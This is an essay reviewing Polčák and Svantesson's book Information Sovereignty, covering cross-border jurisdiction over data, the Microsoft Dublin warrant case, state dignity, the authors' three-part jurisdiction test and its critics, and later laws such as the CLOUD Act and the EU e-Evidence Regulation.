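# Information Sovereignty by Radim Polčák and Dan Svantesson, and its relevance to AI governance

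## Territory and jurisdiction over data before 2017

*Information Sovereignty: Data Privacy, Sovereign Powers and the Rule of Law* is a book of legal theory by Radim Polčák and Dan Jerker B. Svantesson. Polčák works at the Institute of Law and Technology of Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, and Svantesson at the Centre for Commercial Law of Bond University in Australia. Edward Elgar Publishing published the book in Cheltenham, England, on 29 September 2017. It has 268 pages and a foreword by Věra Jourová, then the European Commissioner for Justice, Consumers and Gender Equality.

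Polčák and Svantesson argue that territory is a poor basis for deciding which state has power over data because, as Keele (2018) put it in his review of *Information Sovereignty*, computers routinely transmit and process the same information in several states. They compare a state's control over the information that forms part of its identity with a person's privacy, and propose a three-part test for cases where states' claims conflict.

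### Sovereignty and the kinds of jurisdiction

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and its independence from other states. Irish police may search an office in Dublin on an Irish judge's order, but American police would need Ireland's consent. The duty of non-intervention follows from sovereignty and forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. A government would breach this duty if it armed rebels in a neighbouring country to force a change in that country's constitution.

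Comity is a softer principle, the restraint and respect that states show towards one another's laws and courts. Judges have much discretion over how much weight to give it. In 2014, after American courts had penalised Arab Bank for withholding records it kept abroad, the US government told the Supreme Court that those courts had given too little weight to other countries' interest in enforcing their bank secrecy laws. This argument from comity later caused the government slight embarrassment in the dispute described below.

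Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over a matter, and lawyers usually divide it into three kinds. Legislative jurisdiction is the power to make rules. The European Union used it in its Data Protection Directive, and Taylor (2016) notes in *Permissions and Prohibitions in Data Protection Jurisdiction* that the directive's effects outside Europe caused friction with the United States. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power to judge a case, as when a Swedish court hears a Swedish customer's claim against a foreign web shop. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel obedience, for example by arrest, and states limit it most strictly to their own territory. A state can criminalize acts committed abroad, but its police cannot make arrests there without permission.

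Svantesson added a fourth kind, investigative jurisdiction, the power to gather evidence about a matter. It is conventionally treated as part of enforcement. Svantesson and Gerry (2015) objected in *Access to extraterritorial evidence* that a state may have good reason to investigate something and then take no further step, either because it finds nothing to pursue or because another state is better placed to take the case.

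Their example is a 2007 Canadian judgment, *Lawson v Accusearch*, which Svantesson also used in *Will data privacy change the law?* (2015) on Oxford University Press's blog. Canada's Privacy Commissioner had declined to investigate a complaint against an American company. The judge agreed with her that the Canadian parliament had not legislated for conduct abroad, and accepted that she could neither subpoena the company nor enter its premises in Wyoming. But the judge held that she could still investigate, for instance by going after the company's sources in Canada. Her power to investigate therefore did not depend on a law that applied abroad or on being able to enforce an order against the company.

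### The Harvard Draft

The standard account of when a state may claim jurisdiction goes back to Harvard Research's *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime* (1935), a draft convention that a group of American scholars and lawyers put together from a survey of national penal codes, court decisions and earlier treaties. The Harvard Draft, as it is usually known, never became a treaty, but Svantesson (2015), in *A New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction*, thought it fair to say that its structure had represented international law's approach to jurisdiction ever since.

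The drafters identified and ranked five grounds on which states claimed jurisdiction. The first was territory, which lets a state punish a crime committed wholly or partly on its soil. Nationality came next, and lets a state punish its own citizens for what they do abroad. Every state accepted nationality as a ground, though some used it far more than others.

The protective principle lets a state prosecute foreigners who, while abroad, attack its security or counterfeit its currency, passports or seals. The drafters made an exception for foreigners who were exercising a liberty guaranteed by the law of the place where they acted. Universality lets any state that has custody of the offender prosecute. This was uncontroversial for piracy but tightly restricted for other crimes. If the crime took place in another state, the prosecuting state first had to offer to surrender the suspect to that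 state, and could not then impose a heavier penalty than that state's law allowed.

The fifth ground, the nationality of the victim, was too contested to get its own article. It appears in limited form in a clause on crimes in places that belong to no state.

The drafters thought the reason territory came first was too well understood to need much argument. They quoted George Cornewall Lewis, who had argued in 1859 that the state where a crime happens cares most about suppressing it and is best equipped to do so. They also quoted at length from the French jurist Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, who had given more specific reasons in 1928. A criminal leaves traces at the scene, the witnesses usually live nearby, and moving the evidence elsewhere is expensive. Punishment deters best when it falls close to the offence in time and place. People also think of the state as the sole keeper of order within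 its borders, so a crime there is first of all an affront to that state's authority. Donnedieu de Vabres added that this last idea conflicted more plainly every day with the demands of international commerce.

Legislatures and courts had already begun to extend the territorial principle as crimes came to consist of acts in several places. They claimed jurisdiction over offences that began at home and ended abroad, or the reverse. New York, for instance, treated killing a man in a duel outside the state as murder if the parties had arranged the duel inside it. Under this reading, two places can each have a valid territorial claim to the same crime.

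Svantesson and Gerry cite the Australian case *Ward v The Queen* (1980), in which a man on the Victorian bank of the Murray River was said to have shot a man on the New South Wales bank. The High Court was asked to decide whether the killing happened where he pulled the trigger or where the bullet struck. It did not need to answer, because historical evidence showed that the border was not where everyone had thought and that Victoria should not have tried him.

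The Harvard Draft dealt only with crime and defined jurisdiction as the competence to prosecute and punish. It left criminal procedure almost entirely aside, so it provides very little guidance on who may collect evidence and where. That gap was tolerable in 1935 because the evidence generally lay where Donnedieu de Vabres expected to find it. An email provider, however, can store the evidence in a country where nothing else in the case took place.

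### The Microsoft warrant

On 4 December 2013 James C. Francis IV, a magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for the contents of an email account at Microsoft. He had found probable cause to believe that someone was using it for drug trafficking. He issued the warrant under the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, before the World Wide Web existed. Officials served the warrant at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

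Microsoft handed over the account information that it kept in the United States, but the emails themselves were in Dublin. The Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016) explains that the company stored each customer's mail near the country the customer had named on signing up, so that the service would run faster. It did not check whether the customer had named the right country. After moving an account to Dublin, Microsoft deleted the emails from its American servers, although staff in the United States could still retrieve data from any Microsoft server in the world. Microsoft refused to retrieve the emails and asked the judge to quash the part of the warrant that covered them.

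The US government argued that the warrant did not apply extraterritorially. It said that a warrant under this statute works like a subpoena, which requires the recipient to produce whatever they control, wherever it is. It relied on a 1983 case in which a Swiss commodities trader had to give an American grand jury its business records from overseas. The government also argued that Microsoft, an American company, could retrieve the emails from the United States and would disclose them there, without any American agent entering Ireland.

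Microsoft answered that Congress had used the word "warrant" in the statute, and that American warrants do not apply abroad. It argued that the search and seizure would happen in Dublin, where the emails were stored. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and Microsoft argued that Congress had not done so here. The company also distinguished a firm's own records from correspondence it holds for someone else, which proved important on appeal.

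Francis ruled for the government on 25 April 2014. He conceded that Microsoft's reading was "not inconsistent with the statutory language" but thought the Act's structure, its history and the practical consequences weighed against it. He thought the seizure would take place where officials read the emails, in the United States. Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his ruling. She then held Microsoft in contempt, by agreement of both sides, so that the company could appeal.

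By then the case had attracted twelve outside briefs in Microsoft's support, by Svantesson and Gerry's count, from Apple, Amazon, media organisations, computer scientists, a member of the European Parliament and the Irish government. Ireland said it was willing to consider a request under its mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, the ordinary but rather slow channel through which one state asks another to gather evidence for it.

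On 14 July 2016 a panel of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed. The government had conceded that the Act did not apply abroad, so the court had to decide only whether enforcing this warrant would amount to applying it abroad. The court reasoned that the warrant provisions were meant to protect the privacy of stored messages, and that the invasion of privacy would occur in Dublin, where Microsoft would access them. It made no difference that Microsoft was based in the United States or where the customer was. Nothing in the evidence showed who the customer was or where he lived. The judges added that their ruling served comity.

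The government asked the full court to rehear the case. On 24 January 2017, in *Microsoft Corp. v. United States*, the eight Second Circuit judges who could vote split four to four, which left the panel's decision in place. Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, wrote that privacy "lacks location, let alone nationality", and that placing the data in Ireland was about as useful as placing Santa Claus at the North Pole. He reasoned that if he could read his emails on his phone, they were in an important sense in his pocket.

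Judge José Cabranes, also dissenting, noted that since July Google had begun to disclose only the parts of an account that were on American servers when the warrant arrived. A request to a foreign government for the rest might also fail, because the only Google employees who could see a whole account worked in the United States. On this evidence, a rule meant to respect foreign sovereignty had put some evidence beyond the reach of every state.

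Judge Susan Carney, who had written the panel's opinion, replied that even data that can be recalled instantly is stored somewhere, and that no one disputed where this data was stored. She put a harder case to the dissenters, in which an Irish provider with a branch in the United States holds an Irish citizen's emails in Ireland, and Irish law forbids disclosure. On their reasoning, an American warrant served on the branch would still count as purely domestic. She added that the government's position was hard to reconcile with its brief in the Arab Bank case. But she agreed that the Act was out of date. The panel's decision still stood when the book appeared that September, and Congress amended the statute in the CLOUD Act of 2018.

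### Why Svantesson found both claims plausible

Svantesson had called the situation "nonsensical" in November 2015, before the appeals court ruled. He wrote that both claims were plausible, because all the steps needed to retrieve the emails could be taken from the United States, and all the emails were in Ireland. The wider rules did not settle the dispute. The United States could appeal to territory, nationality and possibly the protective principle, and might even complain that Irish objections interfered with American sovereignty. Ireland could appeal, with at least equal force, to territory, sovereignty, comity and perhaps non-intervention.

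He concluded that territory no longer works as the starting point for judging such claims. Lawyers value it because it seems to give a simple answer once they know where an act took place, but that is of little use if nobody can agree on the location. He regarded the Harvard grounds as rough proxies for deeper considerations that the drafters had never spelled out. Even so, by his own rough figure, territory causes no trouble in 95% of cases, such as traffic offences.

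The later four-to-four vote is decent evidence for Svantesson's view, since eight experienced judges with the same facts divided evenly over what "extraterritorial" meant. But the evidence is limited because they were interpreting an American statute, and confusion in American case law does not necessarily mean that international law is confused too. Svantesson himself wrote on the Oxford blog in May 2015 that he expected Microsoft to win under that statute.

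Carney's opinion also raises a difficulty for his argument. Judges on both sides worried that other countries might use the local offices of American companies to demand data stored in the United States. She wrote that if that prospect is troubling, it is because the place of storage still matters to people. Location may be one factor worth weighing even if it is a bad test on its own.

Polčák and Svantesson had worked on these questions for years, and both had contributed to a 2007 textbook on information technology law from Masaryk University. Polčák's publications by 2016, listed in his *Curriculum vitae* (Polčák, 2019), included a Czech monograph on the internet and the transformation of law (2012), articles on how far law applies online and on the nature of information, and co-written books on electronic evidence and cybersecurity. He had taught at Masaryk since 2003, and from October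 2017 he advised the European Commission on robotics and data protection policy.

Svantesson published the second edition of *Private International Law and the Internet* in 2012 and discussed investigative jurisdiction in *Extraterritoriality in Data Privacy Law* (2013). He developed the argument further in his 2015 articles, one of which, *The (Uncertain) Future of Online Data Privacy*, appeared in the law and technology journal of Polčák's university.

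## The 2017 argument on information, privacy and the state

### Potemkin's laws

Polčák and Svantesson start with what information is and what the law can sensibly demand of it. Their second chapter, "Potemkin's laws", is named after Grigory Potemkin, the Russian statesman who supposedly arranged for Catherine the Great to see cheerful, well-fed subjects when she visited impoverished Crimea in 1787. Polčák (2016) had already explained why the story should interest lawyers in *Informace a data v právu* ("Information and Data in Law").

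He was interested in the order that Potemkin had to obey, and did not care whether the sham villages ever existed. Officials can follow an order to do everything they can for the welfare of the empress's subjects, because it is a rule about their own conduct. But Catherine could hardly check how her officials worked. She could only look at the people in the streets, so for her the order amounted to "the subjects must be well off". That is worded as a command, but it describes a state of affairs. Nobody could bring it about in Crimea, which was poor and where officials habitually stole whatever wealth there was, so Potemkin could comply only by faking it.

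In such cases, lawyers cite an old maxim that no one is bound to do the impossible. Polčák accepts it but points out that it does not define what counts as impossible. Suppose that officials steal, on average, 20% of the money in public contracts. Someone could then argue that complete honesty is beyond human nature, so the ban on theft would cover only theft above that rate.

Legislators rarely make laws that conflict with the laws of physics, since they gain nothing by it, but Polčák thinks information is a major exception. States practised censorship and granted copyright long before scientists had a theory of information, and he complains that lawyers learned little from the theory once it existed.

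### Information as a process

Polčák relies on a theory from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who treated information as the opposite of entropy, or disorder. On this view, information is an increase in a system's order. Polčák concludes that nobody can observe information at a single instant. An observer has to compare the system at two times to see whether it has become more or less ordered.

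Unlike information, data can sit unchanged on a disk. They produce information only when they reach someone in particular circumstances and make a difference. The same data can also produce disorder, and Polčák notes that a true statement sometimes does harm where a lie would have helped. Legislators therefore cannot tell from the data alone what effect the data will have.

Polčák therefore denies that anyone can own information. The owner of a bicycle may keep it, use it, profit from it, dispose of it or destroy it, but none of these rights makes much sense for information, understood as a change in how organised something is. Data are a little more like a bicycle, but people can copy data without limit. He allows two exceptions, where data cannot be separated from the device or service that holds them and where strong encryption ties their use to a key. Even then, he says, the law can protect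 the device or the key instead.

He mocks law firms whose email footers ask anyone who receives a message by mistake to "return" it. To do so literally, the recipient would have to find the message on the storage device, cut it out with scissors accurate to a single electron, and deliver it to the sender. A sensible footer would ask the recipient to delete the message and not use it.

Like that footer, the law Polčák wants would regulate what people do with data and treat the effect on people as the purpose of the rule. His best example is a nearly century-old case about a change in how photographs were used. An actress had posed for mildly risqué photographs in a prestigious society magazine. When the publisher licensed the same photographs to a much less prestigious men's magazine, she sued to protect her reputation and won.

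He also praises a 2014 decision of the Czech Supreme Court on illegally shared films. The court refused to calculate the damage by multiplying the number of downloads by the shop price, because it was unrealistic to assume that everyone who downloaded a film for free would otherwise have bought it.

Some of this is a dispute about words. Lawyers often say "information" when they mean data, and Polčák suspects that a colleague who called information a thing did the same. Legal systems also let people own many intangible things, such as shares in a company. His point about copying is stronger, because rules modelled on possession work badly for something that thousands of people can have at once.

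According to Keele, the book concludes that more than one state may have jurisdiction over the same process. That is plausible, but territory still matters to jurisdiction, because effects happen in places too. In the Microsoft warrant case, the appeals court focused on the invasion of privacy rather than the stored emails, much as Polčák would recommend, and still located the invasion in Dublin.

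People can also obey territorial rules about data, as Google did when it handed over only the data held on its American servers. Such rules may be bad, but they are Potemkin's laws only if "impossible" also covers rules that people can follow but that defeat their own purpose.

### The parallel with privacy

Chapter 4 discusses the book's comparison between a person's privacy and a state's control of its information. Edward Elgar Publishing's summary describes control of information as equally important for a person and a state to keep their sovereign existence. Polčák and Svantesson draw four implications from the comparison and say it has none for a fifth topic, personal data.

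The first implication is that privacy exists independently of rules about data. In his 2016 article, Polčák had treated privacy as the purpose of those rules, so it is more than their sum. By analogy, a state would still have an interest in its population register even if it kept the register on a rented server abroad.

The second concerns the difference between a limitation and a justified infringement. When police read a suspect's letters under a valid warrant, a lawyer can say either that privacy never extended that far (a limitation) or that the police invaded it with good reason (a justified infringement). The choice matters because only an infringement needs a justification each time. The same choice arises when one state copies data that another regards as its own.

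The third implication is "carving one out of another". A tax record, for example, is part of both the taxpayer's private life and the records a government needs to function. If the taxpayer and the government each have a protected sphere, the law has to decide where one gives way to the other.

The fourth is about consent. In 2016 Polčák complained that data protection law uses consent much as property law uses a sale, as though people owned the facts about themselves. The book also seems sceptical of consent between states, which a section title in chapter 3 calls "not the central concept it is assumed to be". This departs significantly from the usual view that consent decides whether foreign police may carry out a search.

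Polčák thought data protection law was wrong to confuse data with information and to give people something close to property in data about them. He would have based their rights on privacy, reputation and the public interest instead. If the same reasoning applies to states, a state does not gain sovereignty over a file merely because the file is about its citizens. The argument would then give little support to governments that claim "data sovereignty" over everything recorded about their populations.

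### Whether a state's claim weighs as much as a person's

The obvious objection is that privacy protects people from those with power over them, and the state is usually the most powerful of these. A person can keep a diary secret without explaining why, but a government that keeps its prison records secret owes an explanation, at least to the people it governs. Philosophers and lawyers have also tended to defend privacy and sovereignty on different grounds. *The Treachery of Images in the Digital Sovereignty Debate* (2020) treats territorial sovereignty and human autonomy as separate themes, drawing on classical definitions of the state for the first and on liberalism and theories of conflict for the second.

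*On Sovereignty* (Svantesson, Haataja and colleagues, 2023) cites research that traces the phrase "information sovereignty" to a Soviet doctrine under which the state had a right to control the news entering and leaving its territory. Polčák and Svantesson mean something else by the phrase, but a censor could use their comparison between a state's information and a person's private life to argue that foreign reporting on the state's prisons is like an invasion of privacy.

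To address this problem, Polčák and Svantesson proposed in the 2017 book that an infringement of sovereignty should have legal consequences only where it affects "state dignity". Some civil wrongs similarly require proof of actual harm before a claimant can win. Svantesson (2023) developed the proposal in *A Starting Point for Re-thinking 'Sovereignty' for the Online Environment*. His main reason for it is that an affront to dignity can vary in severity, whereas under the traditional view an act either violates sovereignty or does not, which he thinks suits the internet badly.

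*On Sovereignty* gives the example of State A hacking State B, deleting research data and altering patient records, which leaves doctors unable to operate safely. A conventional lawyer would first ask whether the computers were in State B. Under the dignity approach, the question is how badly the attack affected State B, so it would not matter if State B had rented storage abroad. A hundred small attacks could also count as one serious wrong, even if no single target was critical.

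In a second example, State C abuses a minority and bans news of the abuse, and another state broadcasts the news to State C's citizens. Svantesson and colleagues say that State C could not complain, because its own conduct had damaged its dignity and the broadcast merely drew attention to that. They compare State C to a criminal who objects that prosecution offends her human dignity.

Svantesson and colleagues argue that a state can have dignity even though it has no feelings to hurt. Companies have no feelings either, they reply, and courts still award them damages for moral injury. They also rely on the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990. French agents had blown up a ship in Auckland harbour, and France later removed them from the island of Hao without New Zealand's agreement. The tribunal found that the removal, though it did no material damage, had injured New Zealand through an "affront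 to the dignity and prestige" of the country and its authorities.

The case shows that international law can recognise an insult to a state, but not that the insult weighs as much as an injury to a person. Companies have rights largely because these are useful to people, and the same is probably true of states. State B has a strong claim because patients could die, and so does a government that hides the names of its informants, because exposure could get them killed. Secrecy that protects only a government's reputation is hardly comparable to privacy. The parallel therefore helps us ask how two protected spheres fit together, but it is a poor guide to how much each should count.

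Svantesson and colleagues acknowledge the other weakness, vagueness, and concede that without further development their test is little more than a "wet finger in the air". They report that North Korea often invokes its dignity against foreign interference and that China did so over sanctions for its treatment of the Uyghurs. They hope a proper legal definition would stop authoritarian states from misusing the idea. That seems optimistic, because someone still has to apply the definition, and the governments most likely to abuse it will want to interpret it themselves.

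Humanitarian intervention illustrates the difficulty. Polčák and Svantesson say that most international lawyers regard the interventions in Kosovo, Haiti and Bosnia as unlawful but legitimate. They themselves prefer to say that the interventions violated no state's dignity. In the terms of chapter 4, this turns a justified infringement into a limitation, so the use of force no longer has to be justified each time. Lawyers who worry about powerful states intervening at will have reason to keep calling such interventions unlawful but legitimate.

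### Legal method

Chapter 5, "The legal culture of the horse", covers how lawyers should reason about the internet. It discusses whether online rules amount to a new legal tradition and whether they need a hierarchy, and ends with a "methodological dilemma". Polčák (2015) had set out three methods to choose from in *Kybernetická bezpečnost jako aktuální fenomén českého práva* ("Cybersecurity as a Current Phenomenon of Czech Law").

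Legal positivists keep rules strictly apart from facts. Polčák objects that this can produce a flawless statute that no engineer could implement. Natural lawyers derive rules from how things are. He thinks that online this leads to the American scholar Lawrence Lessig's slogan that "code is law", and so to rule by whoever writes the code, usually a private company. Polčák prefers the realist method, in which the state makes the rules but demands only what people can manage in practice.

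This supplies the broader notion of impossibility that the Potemkin argument needed. Polčák observes that the old maxim covers only what truly cannot happen, while technology lawyers must also deal with duties that are unmanageable or absurdly expensive. He admits that if lawyers give up a principle whenever it conflicts with reality, they may eventually give up most of their principles, and "reality" may come to mean whatever those in power say it is. His safeguard is the legitimacy of the public bodies that make and apply the law. That is a reasonable answer inside a democracy but a much weaker one between states, since no parliament has authority over them.

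### Cybersecurity and due diligence

In Chapter 7, Polčák and Svantesson apply these ideas to cybersecurity, which they describe as virtualised, privatised and delocalised. In one section they deny any direct link between territory and data, and in the next they ask whether the law should protect an "object or procedure".

Polčák's 2015 article shows why he would choose the procedure. The same router can serve an internet café or a nuclear power station, and its importance for security depends on that use, not its price. Traditional emergency law protects listed objects, such as a particular plant, but Polčák argued that cybersecurity law should protect the flow of information and cover equipment only if a critical process depends on it. He made an exception for backbone networks, whose whole purpose is to keep the wider network running.

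Polčák noted that even the Czech Republic, one of the first countries with a comprehensive cybersecurity law, still used criteria for critical information systems that referred back to lists of critical objects. Legislators may keep returning to buildings because officials can inspect them more easily than processes. The Czech law did follow him in placing duties on network operators and service providers and none on ordinary users, because a provider is much easier to find and can act effectively when something goes wrong.

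Some governments have since moved partway towards the book's view of territory. Svantesson and colleagues found that Canada, Norway and the Czech Republic, among others, accept that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without physical damage if it disrupts the work of government. The Czech Republic gives the example of ransomware that seriously delays pension payments. This test would achieve much of what Svantesson wants the concept of dignity to achieve, and judges would find it easier to apply. But there is still little agreement between governments. The United Kingdom denies that a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace exists, while France says that merely breaking into its computer systems may violate its sovereignty.

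The chapter's later sections discuss "diligent sovereigns" and due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activity under its control from harming other states. In the classic statement of this duty, the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Due diligence suits cybersecurity because it does not require proof that a government carried out an attack, and such proof is hard to obtain.

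Keele offers a useful test case. Hackers in China break into a bank's data centre in the United Kingdom through computers in Thailand, and criminals then defraud customers in four other countries. Thailand has done nothing wrong if it didn't know about the attack. Once British investigators tell the Thai authorities which computers are involved, a diligent state would have those computers disconnected or cleaned.

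This reasoning still depends on territory, since Thailand owes the duty because the computers are there. A duty based on the process would fall on whichever state could interrupt the attack, perhaps the home state of the company that runs the network, and the book has a section on "choosing the information sovereign". Such a duty would also require states to agree on what counts as harm. Almost every government would count the theft from the bank, but some would also count foreign news about their prisons and expect other states to be diligent about stopping it.

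## The three-part test for jurisdiction, its critics and later law

### The test

A duty of diligence sets out how a state should handle harm within its control, but several states may want to act on the same harm. Chapter 6, "A possible method for solving sovereignty clashes", offers a test for deciding which of them may. Svantesson first published the test in November 2015. A state may exercise jurisdiction only if it has a substantial connection to the matter, it has a legitimate interest in the matter, and its claim remains reasonable when weighed against other interests. The test does not cover cases where international law obliges a state to act, for example under a treaty requiring it to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers.

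Svantesson treats territory and nationality as proxies for two deeper considerations, connection and interest. If someone speeds through Brno, the Czech Republic has an obvious connection to the offence and an interest in safe roads, and Brno's location is a quick way to establish both. He thinks the protective principle shows these considerations most clearly, since forgery abroad can harm a state even though nothing happens on its soil.

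Because the proxies are yes-or-no questions while connection and interest come in degrees, Svantesson wants lawyers to stop assuming that a country automatically has a claim over every aspect of data stored there.

Svantesson admitted that the balancing step is less clearly present in the Harvard Draft. He hoped it could take over the role of comity and the duty of non-intervention in disputes about jurisdiction. He deliberately left open whether only states' interests count, or also those of the people and companies affected and of the wider international community.

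### The bank breach

Keele applies the test to his example of the British data centre that hackers in China entered through Thailand. The defrauded customers are in the United States, France, Japan and Brazil, and he concludes that any of the seven states may have a valid claim to some kind of jurisdiction. Their claims differ a good deal.

The United Kingdom has a strong connection, because the hackers broke into computers there, and an interest in the security of banks that operate on its soil. It could reasonably investigate the breach and try the hackers if it gained custody of them. China is connected because the hackers acted there. It has an interest in stopping its residents from robbing foreigners, and it is the only state whose police can arrest them there. A Chinese prosecution would be reasonable even if nobody in China lost money.

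Thailand's claim is weaker. Its connection to the case is real but accidental, because the hackers could have used computers in almost any country. Thailand has a good reason to find out who took over its computers, and that is enough to justify examining the machines. A Thai trial for fraud against Brazilians would be much harder to justify when Brazil is willing to hold one.

The four states with defrauded customers are connected to the fraud through the losses, and each has an interest in protecting its own residents. France could reasonably prosecute the fraud against French customers but would have a weaker case for punishing the fraud in Japan.

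All four would also want the bank's records from the British data centre. Keele suggests that the United States and China might have investigative jurisdiction even though the data centre is in neither country. Suppose an American court ordered the bank's New York branch to produce the records. The order would look reasonable if it covered only American customers and the records were about to disappear. It would look less reasonable if it exposed thousands of British accounts, or if British police had already offered to share what they had found. A break-in at the data centre by American agents would surely fail the test, because the United Kingdom has an interest in controlling the use of force on its own territory.

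The older grounds for jurisdiction produce much the same list of states as the test. Three of the states can base their claims on territory, and the other four on harmful effects at home, which many courts treat as a form of territorial jurisdiction. The test changes the strength of each state's claim and the range of powers that claim supports. It does not rank the states that pass, so it doesn't settle which should act first or prevent the hackers from facing several trials for the same breach.

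### The 2015 debate

*AJIL Unbound*, the online companion to the *American Journal of International Law*, published the 2015 article with replies from three professors. All three agreed that territory is a poor basis for jurisdiction online, but they doubted that the test was new or would be easy to apply.

Ryngaert (2015) writes in *An Urgent Suggestion to Pour Old Wine into New Bottles* that the test's criteria come from section 403 of the Third Restatement of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary of the law. Under the Restatement, a state first had to establish one of the traditional grounds for jurisdiction, such as territory. Section 403 then required the claim to be reasonable. Svantesson's test skips the traditional grounds and considers only connection, interest and reasonableness.

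Ryngaert saw merit in this, because a state that wants jurisdiction can nearly always find some territorial link. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU emissions rules could apply to a whole flight, including the part outside EU airspace, if the plane took off from or landed at an EU airport. American prosecutors charged foreign officials of FIFA, football's governing body, partly because the officials had used American banks and held some meetings in the United States.

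In *Reforming Jurisdiction*, a short piece from December 2015, Svantesson acknowledged that his principles were not new. Their history is more worrying than their lack of novelty, because states have been reluctant to balance interests even under tests that depended on it less than his does. American courts developed this kind of balancing in the 1970s to limit the reach of US antitrust law, but in leading cases of 1988 and 1993 the highest courts of Europe and the United States claimed jurisdiction with little regard for comity. Ryngaert regretted that states had come to treat reasonableness as optional. The Fourth Restatement, published in 2018, kept the need for a genuine connection but concluded that international law does not require case-by-case balancing.

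Outside cyberspace, Ryngaert would keep territory as the basis for jurisdiction, as a convenient shorthand for the three criteria. He thought the state where a crime took place should normally have priority, for reasons of democratic legitimacy and access to evidence. Svantesson could accept most of this, since he expects his test to give the same answers as territory in ordinary cases. However, the boundary between cyberspace and the physical world is hard to draw, because the bank breach happened online but the stolen money and the people who lost it are in particular countries.

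Ginsburg (2015), in his *Comment on “A New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction”*, was concerned with who would apply the test. He agreed that relying on territory produces mistakes, and in the Microsoft case he worried more about too little jurisdiction than too much. Police who could otherwise search an email account with an ordinary warrant might be unable to merely because the server was abroad. But a rule such as territory is easier to administer than a loose standard, and error-prone judges will make fewer mistakes with a rule. Ginsburg therefore supported the change only if the judges could be trusted. He thought international judges were good enough, especially those who had weighed competing interests on constitutional courts.

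Most of these disputes never reach an international judge, though. Every court that heard the Microsoft case was American, and even a competent national judge may find it hard to weigh her own government's interest against a foreign one. Svantesson's piece of December 2015 partly answers this concern, although he did not present it as a reply. He wrote that courts were not meant to apply the three principles directly. Lawyers would use them to develop more detailed rules for each field, and judges would use them to interpret those rules. By 2018 he had gone further and suggested that EU courts could adopt the principles as the standard for assessing claims of jurisdiction, which would return the task of balancing these interests to judges.

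Muir Watt (2015), in *A Private (International) Law Perspective*, found Svantesson's test strongly familiar from private international law, which decides which court and which law should govern disputes between private parties in different countries. In the 1930s American lawyers in this field also relied on territory. By the 1960s critics had shown that judges could use territory to justify almost any outcome, and in the early 1970s a new Restatement replaced it with substantial connections, governmental interests and the needs of the wider legal order. These are very nearly Svantesson's criteria. Muir Watt reported that courts had since worked hard to balance interests without arriving at precise criteria, and she called it an illusion to expect connection and interest to be "any more tractable" than territory. The US Supreme Court had begun to return to territory, in a securities case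 in 2010 and a human rights case in 2013.

She also thought the proposal did not go far enough, because it still concentrates on states when multinational companies and private standard-setters now hold much of the power. The debate continues within private law, where Berman (2025) argues that American courts should base jurisdiction on the connection between a case and a community. He accepts that his principles will not solve every hard case.

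In his article, Svantesson had anticipated the objection that his principles were vague. He replied that territory is just as vague when lawyers cannot agree where an act took place, and he expected his principles to become clearer with use. He thought the change would matter only in "the odd 5%" of cases, a figure he offered only as an illustration.

The first point is right about the Microsoft case, but it shows only that the test is no worse than territory where territory already works badly as a criterion. Muir Watt's history is fairly good evidence that using the test won't make it clearer, since private lawyers had been using similar criteria for over forty years. The 5% figure may also be too low for criminal evidence. Ruohonen (2023), in *Recent Trends in Cross-Border Data Access by Law Enforcement Agencies*, cites a European Commission estimate that 85% of criminal investigations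 need electronic evidence. Much of that evidence raises no foreign claim, but the controversial share is probably growing.

None of the section titles in chapter 6 mentions these critics. According to Edward Elgar Publishing's contents list, interest balancing takes up about seven of the chapter's fifteen pages, while connection and interest take up only about one each. Ginsburg had predicted that balancing would be the key step in practice, and Polčák and Svantesson evidently agreed that it needed the most explanation.

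### Police access to data

In Chapter 8, Polčák and Svantesson apply the test to police who want data held abroad. They criticise "the stranglehold of territoriality" and "an unhelpful obsession with single-factor tests". The second criticism is broader because it also applies to a rule based only on who controls the data.

Mutual legal assistance, the ordinary channel for obtaining evidence from another country, was under strain when the book appeared. Ruohonen reports that states have signed over 800 such treaties, that a request can take months or years, and that a state may refuse one if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. He notes that good public data on these delays is scarce. Police have often gone directly to technology companies instead, which leaves the companies to judge whether a request respects human rights. A cloud company sometimes does not know where a file is,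 because it spreads copies over servers in several countries.

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, settled the Microsoft dispute by requiring providers served with an American order to produce any data covered by the order that is in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. The US government obtained a new warrant against Microsoft under the Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot in April. Judge Carney's hypothetical Irish company with an American branch would probably now have to produce an Irish customer's emails if it controlled them and American courts had jurisdiction over it.

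The Act provides for balancing only as an exception. A provider may ask a court to cancel or modify an order if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States. The court then weighs, among other things, both governments' interests, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the evidence another way. This is close to Svantesson's third step, but few providers can use it. No country had such an agreement when the Act passed. The British one took effect in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024. Where there is no agreement, a provider has to rely on the older and less certain doctrine of comity.

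The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in July 2023, also does not make jurisdiction depend on where data is stored. It lets a judge in one member state order a provider in another to produce data "regardless of the location of the data" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*). Prosecutors may also issue orders for less sensitive data, such as a subscriber's name. Sachoulidou (2024) explains in *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters* that this formalises the voluntary cooperation police had been seeking from companies.

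The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. For some orders that seek the content of messages or records of who contacted whom, the authorities of the country where the provider has its establishment or legal representative also receive a copy. They may refuse the order if, for instance, it would manifestly breach fundamental rights or the conduct is not a crime there. The power to object has thus moved from the country that houses the server to the country where the provider is established or represented.

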